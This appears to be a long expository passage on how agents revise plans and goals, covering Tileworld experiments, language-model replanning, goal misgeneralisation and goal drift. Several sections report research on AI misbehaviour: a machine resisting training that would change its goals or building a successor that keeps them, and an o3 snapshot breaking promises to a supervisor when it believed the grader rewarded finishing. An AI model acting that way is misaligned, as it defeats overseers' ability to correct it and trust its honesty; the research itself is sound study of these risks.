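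Totschnig could answer that recognising a value involves being moved by it. But then the machine already wanted to do whatever it found valuable, and making paper clips was only its first idea of what was valuable. On this reading, the machine has replaced an instrumental goal, and Omohundro and Bostrom's argument applies to its final goal. The argument still holds but is much less informative, because knowing that an agent will never change a final goal as broad as "do what is worth doing" barely helps us predict what it will do.

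The argument is therefore sound, apart from cases like the factory owner's offer, for a machine that has one definite final goal and judges every change to itself by that goal. It doesn't show that every capable agent must work this way. Totschnig describes an agent whose goals depend instead on its beliefs about what is valuable, but doesn't show that an intelligent machine would have to work that way either.

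### When learning changes the goal

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about what an agent would choose, but an agent's goals can also change without it choosing to change them. Adams and Dickinson's rats stopped wanting a certain kind of pellet after falling ill, without weighing up the advantages of disliking it. Training can change an artificial agent's goals in a similar way. A learning algorithm adjusts the network after each attempt, whether or not the adjustment serves the agent's present goals, so a machine that would never choose to want staples could still come to want them.

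An agent that can foresee a change in its goals can choose whether to try to prevent it. Someone may refuse to try a drug because she doesn't want to come to crave it. Similarly, a machine that understood its own training might try to stop that training from changing its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* aims to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to resist such changes, so that people can still update them. It also considers a stricter requirement, that any new agents the machine has reason to create must accept updates too. Otherwise, the machine could build a successor that keeps the old goal and then let people change its own.

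People sometimes use learning to change their goals on purpose. A man who is bored by opera might buy a season ticket, hoping to grow to love it. He chooses the experience for reasons he already has, perhaps because his wife loves opera, but he can't choose what he will care about afterward.

In the experiments on agents that set their own tasks, no agent clearly changed a final goal in either way. The island agents learned by writing notes, while their underlying model stayed the same. Gaven and colleagues' agent changed its network, but its rule for choosing what to practise remained fixed.

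Learning can make an agent give up a good goal as well as one that has become pointless. The rats, for example, gave up a good food because the experimenters had made them ill.

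## When to keep and when to drop a plan in a changing environment

Suppose a delivery robot has twelve parcels and a planned route through a building. While it works, people close doors, leave trolleys in corridors and cancel deliveries. Its goal, to deliver as many parcels as it can, stays the same. How often should it stop to check whether its route is still a good one?

An agent that checks its plan at every corner spends too much time deliberating and may turn back halfway down a corridor because another route now looks slightly shorter, while one that never checks will keep heading to an office that closed an hour ago. Bratman argues that plans should be stable but doesn't specify how stable, and the BDI control loop includes a step for deciding when to reconsider but doesn't specify how to decide. Computer scientists have run experiments on this question since about 1990.

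### Chasing holes

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a game in which a simulated robot pushes tiles into holes on a grid that changes unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and its world. Pollack and Ringuette built the game to test the idea that the best way for an agent to manage its own thinking depends largely on its environment.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simplified the game in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They removed the tiles, so their agent scored just by reaching a hole. Holes appeared at random, stayed for a while and vanished whether or not the agent had reached them. The agent chose a hole, planned a path and followed it one square at a time. They measured the agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have earned.

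They varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to plan, and how many steps it carried out before planning again. The most cautious agent replanned after every step, while a bold one carried out its whole plan first.

Bold agents did better than cautious ones when planning took a long time. If a hole is eight squares away, each move takes one unit of time and making a plan takes four, a bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 8 = 12 units. A cautious agent plans before every move and arrives after 8 × (4 + 1) = 40, by which time the hole may have gone. If a plan takes only one unit, the times are 9 and 16. Cautious agents caught up when planning was quick and the world changed rapidly, because bold agents then spent much of their time walking towards holes that no longer existed.

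Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned whenever its target hole vanished. It beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change tested. Checking that a hole is still there takes far less time than planning, and this agent replanned early only when its current plan had certainly become useless. Rao and Georgeff would call its commitment single-minded, and the third delivery robot works the same way.

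Each experiment consisted of only five games, so small differences between the agents may be due to chance. The method relies on the agent being able to find out easily that its target has gone. A robot on the ground floor can't see that an office on the third floor has closed, so it might do better to call ahead than to replan or trust its plan.

### A rule for when to think

Kinny and Georgeff fixed each agent's boldness in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to choose for itself as conditions changed. They adapted a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated thinking as one more action with a value of its own:

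value of deliberating = expected improvement in what the agent does next − cost of the time it takes

The agent should deliberate when it estimates that this value is positive. For the simplified Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge turned the principle into a rule. The agent carries on if

distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

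The more holes have opened, the more likely it is that one of them is close. Suppose the average distance is 10 and the agent's chosen hole is 4 moves away. If two holes have probably opened, the threshold is 10/2 = 5, so the agent carries on. If three have probably opened, the threshold is 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the agent stops to choose again. An agent one move from its hole will almost always finish.

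They compared this agent with a bold and a cautious one in 25 trials on a 20-by-20 grid. At the slowest setting, the world took one step for each step the agent took, and a hole lasted for hundreds of the agent's moves. At the fastest, the world took 80 steps for each of the agent's, and a hole lasted for 3 to 12 moves.

| Time needed to make a plan | Bold against cautious | The agent with the rule |
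|---|---|---|
| None | Bold does better until the world takes about 28 steps for each of the agent's, then cautious does better | Beats both at every rate of change |
| Four steps | Cautious suffers badly | About as effective as bold, with far fewer moves |

The rule lost most of its lead when planning was slow, perhaps because it leaves out the part of the theory that accounts for the time deliberating takes. The agent kept to its plans less firmly as planning became slower, because more holes opened while it was planning and the rule counted them. Schut and Wooldridge defend this by pointing out that a slow planner's information goes out of date sooner, but a slow planner also loses more each time it stops.

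The agent was also told how often holes appeared, and that rate never changed during a game. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have to learn how often doors close, and its estimate might be wrong if it learned on a quiet Sunday and then worked on busier days.

An agent can avoid estimating rates by tracking what its plan depends on. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes agents that record the facts they relied on in reasoning about a subtask and reconsider the subtask when one of those facts changes. These agents did better than less cautious ones in a fast-changing flight simulation. They may be too cautious for an environment that rarely changes, since a fact can change without making the plan worse.

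### Language models that plan too often

A language-model agent plans by writing text, which takes time and money. A popular design called ReAct has the model reason before every action, which makes it an extreme case of a cautious agent.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested how often an agent should plan. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, play a survival game like Minecraft and a game that involved searching a network of connected points. They told it to plan before every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. In both games, it did best when it planned at an intermediate interval. In the search game, it backtracked most often when it planned before every step.

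These games wait for the player, so planning used up no game time. The harm seems to have come from the plans themselves. A model that writes a new plan at every step may change direction for no good reason and leave half its work unfinished. Paglieri and colleagues therefore add a cost that the Tileworld rule lacks. An agent should plan only when

expected gain from a new plan > cost of writing it + cost of the delay + cost of instability

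They model the cost of instability as proportional to how often the agent plans times (1 − the average quality of its plans). If an agent's plans were always perfect, this cost would be zero, however often it planned.

Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work, because they tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues had more success with training. They showed an 8-billion-parameter model examples of play in which plans came at varied intervals, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a small penalty for the length of each plan. It scored 0.387, slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's 0.379, and wrote 85 per cent less text. Without the examples, a model trained to plan when it chose did worse than one trained never to plan.

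*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite about how often to replan. Its agent did best in a simple grid world when it updated its plan at every step. When it updated only every five steps, its success rate fell by about 15 per cent and its routes averaged 24.5 steps, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two steps and fewer still when it updated at every step. However, *PilotRL* uses the strategy of updating at every step, so the comparison may have favoured what the model was used to. Both results could also hold if training had improved the agent's plans, since frequent replanning does less harm when the plans are good. Both experiments used Llama 3 models, which are now old, and stronger models may write steadier plans.

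The world keeps changing while a physical robot thinks. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, limited how often a robot controlled by language models could replan. The robot replans only if something triggers it, such as a failed action, and a minimum number of steps have passed both since it last replanned and since its plan last changed. After repeated failures, the system can relax these limits. It also shortens the text the model reads each time.

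| Robot arm's task | Success with one plan, never revised | Success with unlimited replanning | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up fruit | 8% | 24%, with 3.4 replans per attempt | 40%, with 1.9 |
| Pushing a block into position | 0% | 12%, with 3.8 replans per attempt | 32%, with 2.2 |

In the fruit task, one replan in twenty took more than 29 seconds without limits, and more than about 23 seconds with them. The experiment on the arm doesn't show how much of the benefit came from replanning less often and how much from giving the model less input. Replanning isn't always useful. In one simulated navigation task, robots reached their destination 53.3 per cent of the time whether they replanned several times or not at all.

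Limits based on counting steps don't account for what has happened since the agent made its plan. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) instead has the agent replan when a "staleness" score passes a threshold. The score reflects the plan's age, how far the agent has moved, and how objects and hazards have changed. This extends the check for a vanished hole to the whole scene, but the designer still has to choose the threshold.

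### Planning on guesses

A plan can also fail when the world hasn't changed, because the agent guessed wrong about something it couldn't see. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dealing with this. An "aggressive" agent makes assumptions about whatever it doesn't know, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when an action fails. A "conservative" agent plans only as far as its observations allow, for example to the next unexplored room, then looks again.

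In one task, an agent had to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without being told how the rooms connected. In some trials, Huang and colleagues gave the aggressive agents statistics about the layouts, such as that one room was west of another 83 per cent of the time. In the other task, agents moved household objects between rooms and could use common sense about where people keep things. The language models either wrote the actions themselves or described the problem in a formal language for a conventional planning program to solve.

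Conservative and aggressive agents succeeded about equally often, but conservative agents usually made far fewer failed attempts. In the household task, however, conservative agents made more failed attempts than aggressive ones when a planning program produced the actions. Aggressive agents with statistics about the building called the language model about 40 per cent less often than conservative agents. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and made many more failed attempts.

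Huang and colleagues never gave the statistics to the conservative agents because they counted any use of the statistics as commitment. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the value of knowing the statistics from the value of planning further ahead. A conservative agent could use the statistics to choose which room to explore first without basing a whole plan on them.

When a model wrote a formal description of the building, it treated the likely connections almost as facts. A robot that does this may make a ten-step plan that depends on a door that is open only 83 per cent of the time. If a plan relies on five such doors, and they open independently, the chance that all five are open is 0.83⁵, or about 39 per cent. The statistics in the experiment were exactly right for the set of buildings, so Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much worse the agents would do with inaccurate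 statistics.

They recommend planning far ahead when the agent has reliable information and can easily undo mistakes, such as clicking the wrong link on a familiar website. They recommend the conservative approach in a laboratory, where a wrong step may ruin the sample. They also tried agents that began aggressively and became conservative after a set number of failures. When the model wrote the actions itself, these agents had fewer failures than purely aggressive ones and needed about as few calls.

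### Repair it or start again

An agent that decides to reconsider a broken plan can repair it, replace it or give up the goal. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of revising a holiday itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. The comparison used 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once.

The full replanner had a language model extract the traveller's requirements, then searched for a new itinerary that met them, ignoring the old one. The repair program used no language model. It replaced the part of the plan that contained the broken booking, and if that didn't work, it replaced a larger part. The third method asked a language model to add, replace or delete individual items. These are the results when the methods with a language model used Gemini 3.8 Flash:

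| | Full replanning | Repair | Editing by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disruption: cases handled correctly | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Changes per successful revision | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the itinerary kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Several disruptions: cases handled correctly | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes per successful revision | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of the itinerary kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |

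With a single disruption, the replanner handled only one more case than the repair program but changed more than six times as much of the trip. With several disruptions, the replanner did better than repair when run with Gemini, but handled fewer cases than repair with either of the other two language models. Repair also reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 harder cases.

The replanner made so many changes partly because it had no instruction to avoid them. A replanner designed to favor itineraries close to the old one might keep much more of it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an agent ignores its old plan, but doesn't establish that replanning has to be so disruptive.

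In 125 of the single-disruption cases, the traveller's requirements had become impossible to meet, so the right response was to report this. An agent that can't tell an impossible task from a hard one will keep revising its plan when it should stop. Repair recognised all 125 cases, as did both of the other methods with Gemini. With the language model Qwen 3.8 Flash, the editing method recognised only 48 per cent.

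Language models can also choose between small and large revisions. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had small models attempt 104 tasks on live websites. The models had more trouble carrying out steps than planning them. When a model failed at part of its plan, it judged whether the plan was worth saving, then either continued from the last part that had worked or wrote a new plan. One round of this substantially improved success, although the revised plans matched human plans less closely than the originals did.

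Judging which finished work to keep is harder than it looks. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, considers an agent that has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user adds "Also check the reviews", all the finished work is still good. If the user says "I'd rather be near the airport", the location filter is wrong, and so is everything after it. Someone who looked only at the rating filter would wrongly keep its results because its own rule hadn't changed.

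Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule applied to each step in isolation can always avoid both out-of-date results and wasted work. Chowdhury instead asks the language model once what has changed, then has an ordinary program trace which steps depended on it. When the program gets the right answer, the agent finishes a set of simulated travel tasks for 43 per cent less than if it started again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, achieved 90 per cent of the possible saving when it answered the single question about reworded requests, and 44 per cent when it judged each step separately. Chowdhury generated the requests instead of collecting them from users, whose changes of mind may be harder to classify.

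Forgetting the old plan may also help. In a different set of tasks, Chowdhury let GPT-5 agents keep their finished work and the full record of their conversation, and they completed 11 per cent of the revised tasks, no more than if they had started again. When Chowdhury replaced only the record with a short summary of what was done and what remained, they completed 52 per cent.

### How one broken step spreads

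The hotel example suggests that the damage from a broken step depends on how many other steps relied on it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out the average size of this effect.

Take a plan of 12 steps in series, where each step relies on the one before. If step 12 breaks, the agent has to recheck only that step. If step 11 breaks, it has to recheck two steps, and if step 1 breaks, it has to recheck all 12. If every step is equally likely to break, the average is

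(1 + 2 + … + 12) ÷ 12 = 78 ÷ 12 = 6.5

Now divide the same 12 steps into three parallel chains of four, so that no chain relies on another. A broken step affects only the later steps in its own chain, and the average is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5

In any plan with *n* steps, a broken step affects an average of 1 + R ÷ *n* steps, including itself, where R is the number of pairs in which one step relies on the other, directly or through steps in between. The serial plan has 66 such pairs, and 1 + 66 ÷ 12 is again 6.5. The three chains have 6 pairs each, 18 in total, so their average is 2.5. If all the steps are independent, R is 0 and a broken step affects only itself. A serial plan has the highest possible average, (*n* + 1) ÷ 2.

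The delivery robot could use this result when it plans its morning. If it sorts its parcels into a separate trip for each floor, a closed door on the second floor needn't change its plans for the third. The serial route might be slightly quicker if nothing goes wrong.

These averages describe the worst case, because rechecking a step doesn't always mean changing it. If the robot's usual lift is out of order and another lift stops at the same floor, the rest of the plan still works. The formula also assumes that only one step breaks. When several break at once, the steps they affect may overlap, so adding up the separate averages can overstate the number of steps affected.

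### Plans that other people rely on

Tewari chooses between repairing, replanning and giving up based on the extent of the damage. Repair usually takes less effort when the damage is slight, but it may produce a worse plan than replanning would. Each option also changes some steps, and every change may inconvenience people who were counting on the old plan.

Suppose a finished job is worth 100. Repairing the plan costs 5, makes the result 10 points worse and changes 2 steps. Replanning costs 8, gives the best result still available and changes 9 steps. Handing the job to a person is worth 20. The best choice depends on how much each changed step costs other people:

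| Cost to others of each changed step | Repair | Replan | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 − 10 − 5 = 85 | 100 − 8 = 92 | 20 |
| 1 | 83 | 83 | 20 |
| 2 | 81 | 74 | 20 |

If nobody is relying on the plan, the agent should replan. If each change harms others by more than 1, it should repair the old plan, even though a new one would be better for the job itself. Deeper damage makes repair less attractive, and beyond some point the agent should replan. If replanning and repair are both worth less than 20, the agent should hand the job over. Tewari also shows that the agent should measure the damage first only if the result could change its choice.

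Bratman's two reasons for deciding in advance were that thinking takes time and that people need to coordinate. Language models are reducing the time and effort needed to think. In Tewari's model, if replanning takes no time or effort and nobody relies on the plan, the agent should replan after every disturbance unless a repair would fix the plan perfectly with no time or effort. When replanning is this easy, only other people's reliance on a plan can justify keeping it over a better one.

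This conclusion assumes that a new plan will be the best one available. The language models that Paglieri and colleagues tested went back and forth when they planned too often, even though the game did not advance while they planned. An agent that can't trust its new plans has a reason to keep the old one even when planning takes little time or computation. Tewari extends the model to allow for failed replanning, which makes repair more attractive.

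If revising a plan always takes a fixed amount of time or effort, the agent should also put up with small faults, and sometimes continue with a plan it wouldn't choose if it were starting now. But a route with six detours may be harder to adjust than a new one, and Tewari assumes that each repair adds to this "patch debt" until the agent does better to start again. That is plausible for many plans, though a good repair can also make a plan simpler. Tewari checked the mathematics on thousands of simulated cases but didn't test the policy on working agents.

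An agent's measure of success may leave out the people who rely on its plan. A caretaker might arrange to unlock a storeroom at ten because the robot's published route has it arriving then. If the robot reorders its stops at half past nine to save two minutes, it leaves the caretaker waiting at the door. Tewari recommends that designers penalize an agent for each step it changes, with a penalty that reflects this kind of trouble. The right penalty depends on how much notice people get, since a message at half past nine may be enough to free the robot to change its plan, but one sent at a minute to ten is not.

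## Goals that fail when conditions change

An agent can revise its plans at the right moments and still do the wrong thing if its goal is wrong. This could happen to the delivery robot in three ways.

The goal may no longer serve its purpose, as with the door signs for the firm that had moved out.

Training may also have given the robot a goal its designers did not intend. Suppose they reward it for each delivery in a building where every recipient works at the far end of a corridor. It may learn to take parcels to the ends of corridors, and nobody will notice until it works somewhere else.

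The robot's goal may also shift while it works. If the dispatcher asks it to collect misdirected parcels in the morning so that it can deliver them after lunch, it may still be collecting parcels at five o'clock instead of delivering them.

An agent that judges its own goals needs a standard to judge them by, and it could learn the wrong standard in training or lose the right one during deployment. We look at these two failures before the argument that self-directed agents are less brittle, which is about goals that have lost their purpose.

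### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that has led to rewards more likely. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped and dodged skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

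They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. An agent that fell into the first pit would also have failed, but through lack of ability. Misgeneralisation can be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do harm that an incompetent one couldn't.

Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent's reward must be low in the new conditions, and on average

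p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where τ is the agent's path through the level. The left side is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward or other, and the right side is its probability if the agent is a mere device, following rules that nobody has optimised for anything. As in Dennett's theory, talk of goals has to predict the behaviour better than the alternative does.

An agent can also collect coins without aiming at them. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the changed levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

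Langosco and colleagues think misgeneralisation requires training varied enough for the agent to acquire robust abilities, and a proxy, which is a different goal that is correlated with the intended one during training but not later. The agent is more likely to learn the proxy if it is simpler than the intended goal or brings more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. By the standard of reproductive success, a couple who choose to have no children have misgeneralised, though few people would conclude that the couple should change their minds.

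Sometimes the proxy is a means to the intended goal. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent routinely collected all the keys, including those it could never use, before opening the remaining chests.

In a maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. If the designers wanted it to seek lines, the agent misgeneralised, but it could not have learned from its training whether the colour or the shape mattered.

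More varied training can supply the missing information. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere.

### Situations that tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how many such levels an agent needs, and what happens when nobody knows which ones they are. It uses a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in mazes. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

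A maze distinguishes the proxy goal, reaching the corner, from the true goal, reaching the cheese, if some behaviour that is best for the proxy scores more than a set amount, C, below the best possible score for the true goal. It does not distinguish them if every behaviour that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* as one in which distinguishing mazes make up a share α of the training mazes and a larger share β of those the agent meets later. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

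Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes, here one in a thousand, and the mouse scores 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.999. Training rarely finds the perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it can produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse scores 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if α is no larger than the margin of error in training, maximising the average score can produce an agent that pursues a proxy, such as the corner, instead of the goal.

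Their remedy is to train on regret instead of the average score:

regret in a maze = best possible score in that maze − the agent's score

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in every maze where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those mazes are. A second program, the adversary, therefore searches for mazes where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. The aim, called minimax regret, is to minimise the agent's regret on the worst selection of mazes an adversary could make. An agent within a given margin of this aim is also within that margin of the best possible score on any later mixture of the same kinds of maze.

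That proof assumes a perfect adversary, so the researchers also tested real ones. They varied α from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent in three tasks. Standard training, which draws mazes from a fixed distribution, needed the following shares to produce the intended behaviour:

| True goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner where it usually is | About 10% |
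| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish it usually lies on | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with a share of 1 per cent, and some with less. The best method, which also made small edits to difficult levels, resisted misgeneralisation in all three tasks at every share above zero. But it relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible score for each level. Without that algorithm, the method had to treat the highest score an agent had achieved on a level as the best possible. In the chest task, agents seldom reached a high score by chance, so the adversary underestimated their regret and the method did worse than standard training.

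Even with a perfect adversary, regret-based training needs a reward that is correct in the situations the adversary finds. It can find a maze where the cheese is not in the corner, but somebody must already have decided to reward reaching the cheese rather than the corner. If the designers of the delivery robot reward every delivery, no amount of searching will teach it that delivering signs to an empty office is pointless, because those deliveries still earn the full reward.

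### Pleasing the grader

Developers often train language models with automatic graders, so a model could learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. This proxy is especially hard to separate from the intended goal because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves exactly like one that cares about their wishes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards or what it believes its developer wants. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same task, and the researchers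 check whose supposed preference each one follows. They used training to instill these beliefs because a model that reads such claims in its instructions may suspect a test.

Højmark and colleagues tested snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, taken early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In the main honesty task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding job only by breaking that promise.

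| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended far more than the early one's on what it believed about the grader, though a tester who saw only the right-hand column would have judged it the more honest of the two. It had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. But when they convinced it that the grader valued honesty, it nearly always kept its promise, even though the same documents said that the leadership cared more about finishing.

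A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the snapshots sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The trend was weak or uncertain in two of the four main tests, and o3 is now an old model. But Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5, a much newer model.

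More varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun, but it may not fix a model that aims to satisfy the grader rather than do what the developers want. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, no training situation distinguishes the two goals, so α is zero. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, the situations where it does so distinguish the goals, but in them training rewards the model that follows the grader.

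In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result, that no feedback-based training method that depends only on a program's behavior can guarantee an honest program, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still produce one. For example, a program that answers questions about the weather could report what it believes, or it could report what its evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, the answers are the same. If a wind gauge later jams at zero and the evaluators don't know, the honest program says that it is probably windy, and the other says that there is no wind.

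### Goals that drift

The agents described so far had the wrong goal before conditions changed. An agent can also start with the right goal and move away from it, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call goal drift in *Technical Report*. They had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the models to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in, then sent messages during the simulation that encouraged another, such as profit. No message told the model to change its goal, but an investor might complain that the fund's low returns were hurting pensioners.

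They measured drift as

drift = share of the budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure − the same share under pressure

If a model invests 80 per cent of its money in low-emission companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Four models from 2024 drifted by 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and by 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. They drifted much less when the instructions also stated that the assigned goal was their only one.

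In a harder test, the models first had to make money so that they could cut emissions later. The longer they spent making money, the worse most of them were at switching back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The models were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the models drifted because the original instructions were far back in the text. When they replaced the money-making phase with one repeated symbol, keeping the text just as long, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the model's earlier responses with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.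 That would make drift more like the habit of the rats that kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. But models that drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal when asked, so in some runs the change was not only in their habits.

Newer models resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely drifted over 30 rounds of the same game. Menon and colleagues then had the models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of this test. Several models named the right goal and put new money into the right shares but never sold the wrong ones.

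Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions partway through, from making a profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first. A model that gives its own history too much weight can therefore stick to an outdated goal as well as abandon one it should keep. Making agents hold their goals more firmly would help only with the second problem. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that never drift may also be harder to correct.

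*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift is hard to catch early because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. The paper trains a second agent to watch for drift and correct it, since a plan doesn't prevent drift and a check at the end may come after much wasted work. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simulation in which models ran a vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly related to how full the model's context window was, so a larger one might not prevent them.

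### Does self-direction cure brittleness?

The argument for self-direction runs as follows:

1. Changed conditions can make a goal pointless.
2. Only an agent that judges its goals by some further standard can notice this.
3. An agent that notices can adopt a better goal.
4. So agents that judge their own goals cope better with change.

The door signs are enough to establish step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are harder to assess, but researchers have built agents that come close to what they describe. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, designed a program called ARTUE that reconsiders its goals when something unexpected happens, an approach they named goal-driven autonomy. In one scenario, its ship is carrying cargo when a storm blows up:

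1. ARTUE compares what it observes with what its plan predicted, and finds a discrepancy.
2. It looks for an explanation, and concludes that a storm is coming.
3. It creates a new goal, to take shelter.
4. It ranks its goals by importance, and makes a plan for the one at the top.

When another ship starts to sink, ARTUE can use the same process to adopt the goal of rescuing the people on board. Molineaux and colleagues found that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components contributed to this.

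A fair test has to compare ARTUE with an agent that is just as good at finding new routes but keeps its original goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) continued the work and, according to *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017), made such a comparison. The agent that could change its goals beat both an agent that planned once and an agent that kept replanning for its original goal.

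This is the best direct evidence for the argument, but the agents differed in more than their freedom to change goals. Experts had written rules for ARTUE that specified which goals to adopt in which circumstances and how important each goal was. An agent given only the goal of delivering cargo has no information about storms or drowning sailors. ARTUE may have done better because its designers gave it more information about what they wanted.

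*Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) tests whether a planner can work without a separate component for choosing goals. In its simulation, a navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines, and its only goal is to keep costs low. Moving costs 1, a hit on a cargo ship costs 20 and losing one costs 80. Before each move, the planner generates 30 possible arrangements of the submarines, plans five steps ahead in each, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

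The ship controlled by McKenney and Ruml's planner patrolled without being told to. In one run it believed there were no submarines and stayed still because moving counted against it, then had to replan when submarines attacked two cargo ships at once. Over 200 random worlds, it did better than ships that followed fixed patrols or went to help after an attack, and worse only than a planner that could see every submarine. McKenney and Ruml didn't run ARTUE in the same worlds, so they haven't shown that their planner is as good as ARTUE. They did show that an agent can switch between patrolling, hunting and waiting without changing its final goal. ARTUE did worse without its goal-choosing component, but they reply that this doesn't mean other agents need one, just as a petrol engine can stop working without its carburettor while engines with fuel injection don't need one.

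Both programs evaluate what they are doing against a further standard that people supplied. The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than step 4, namely that an agent copes better with change if it has some standard beyond its immediate task, whether or not that standard is its own. The dispatcher could get much the same benefit by telling the delivery robot what the parcel is for.

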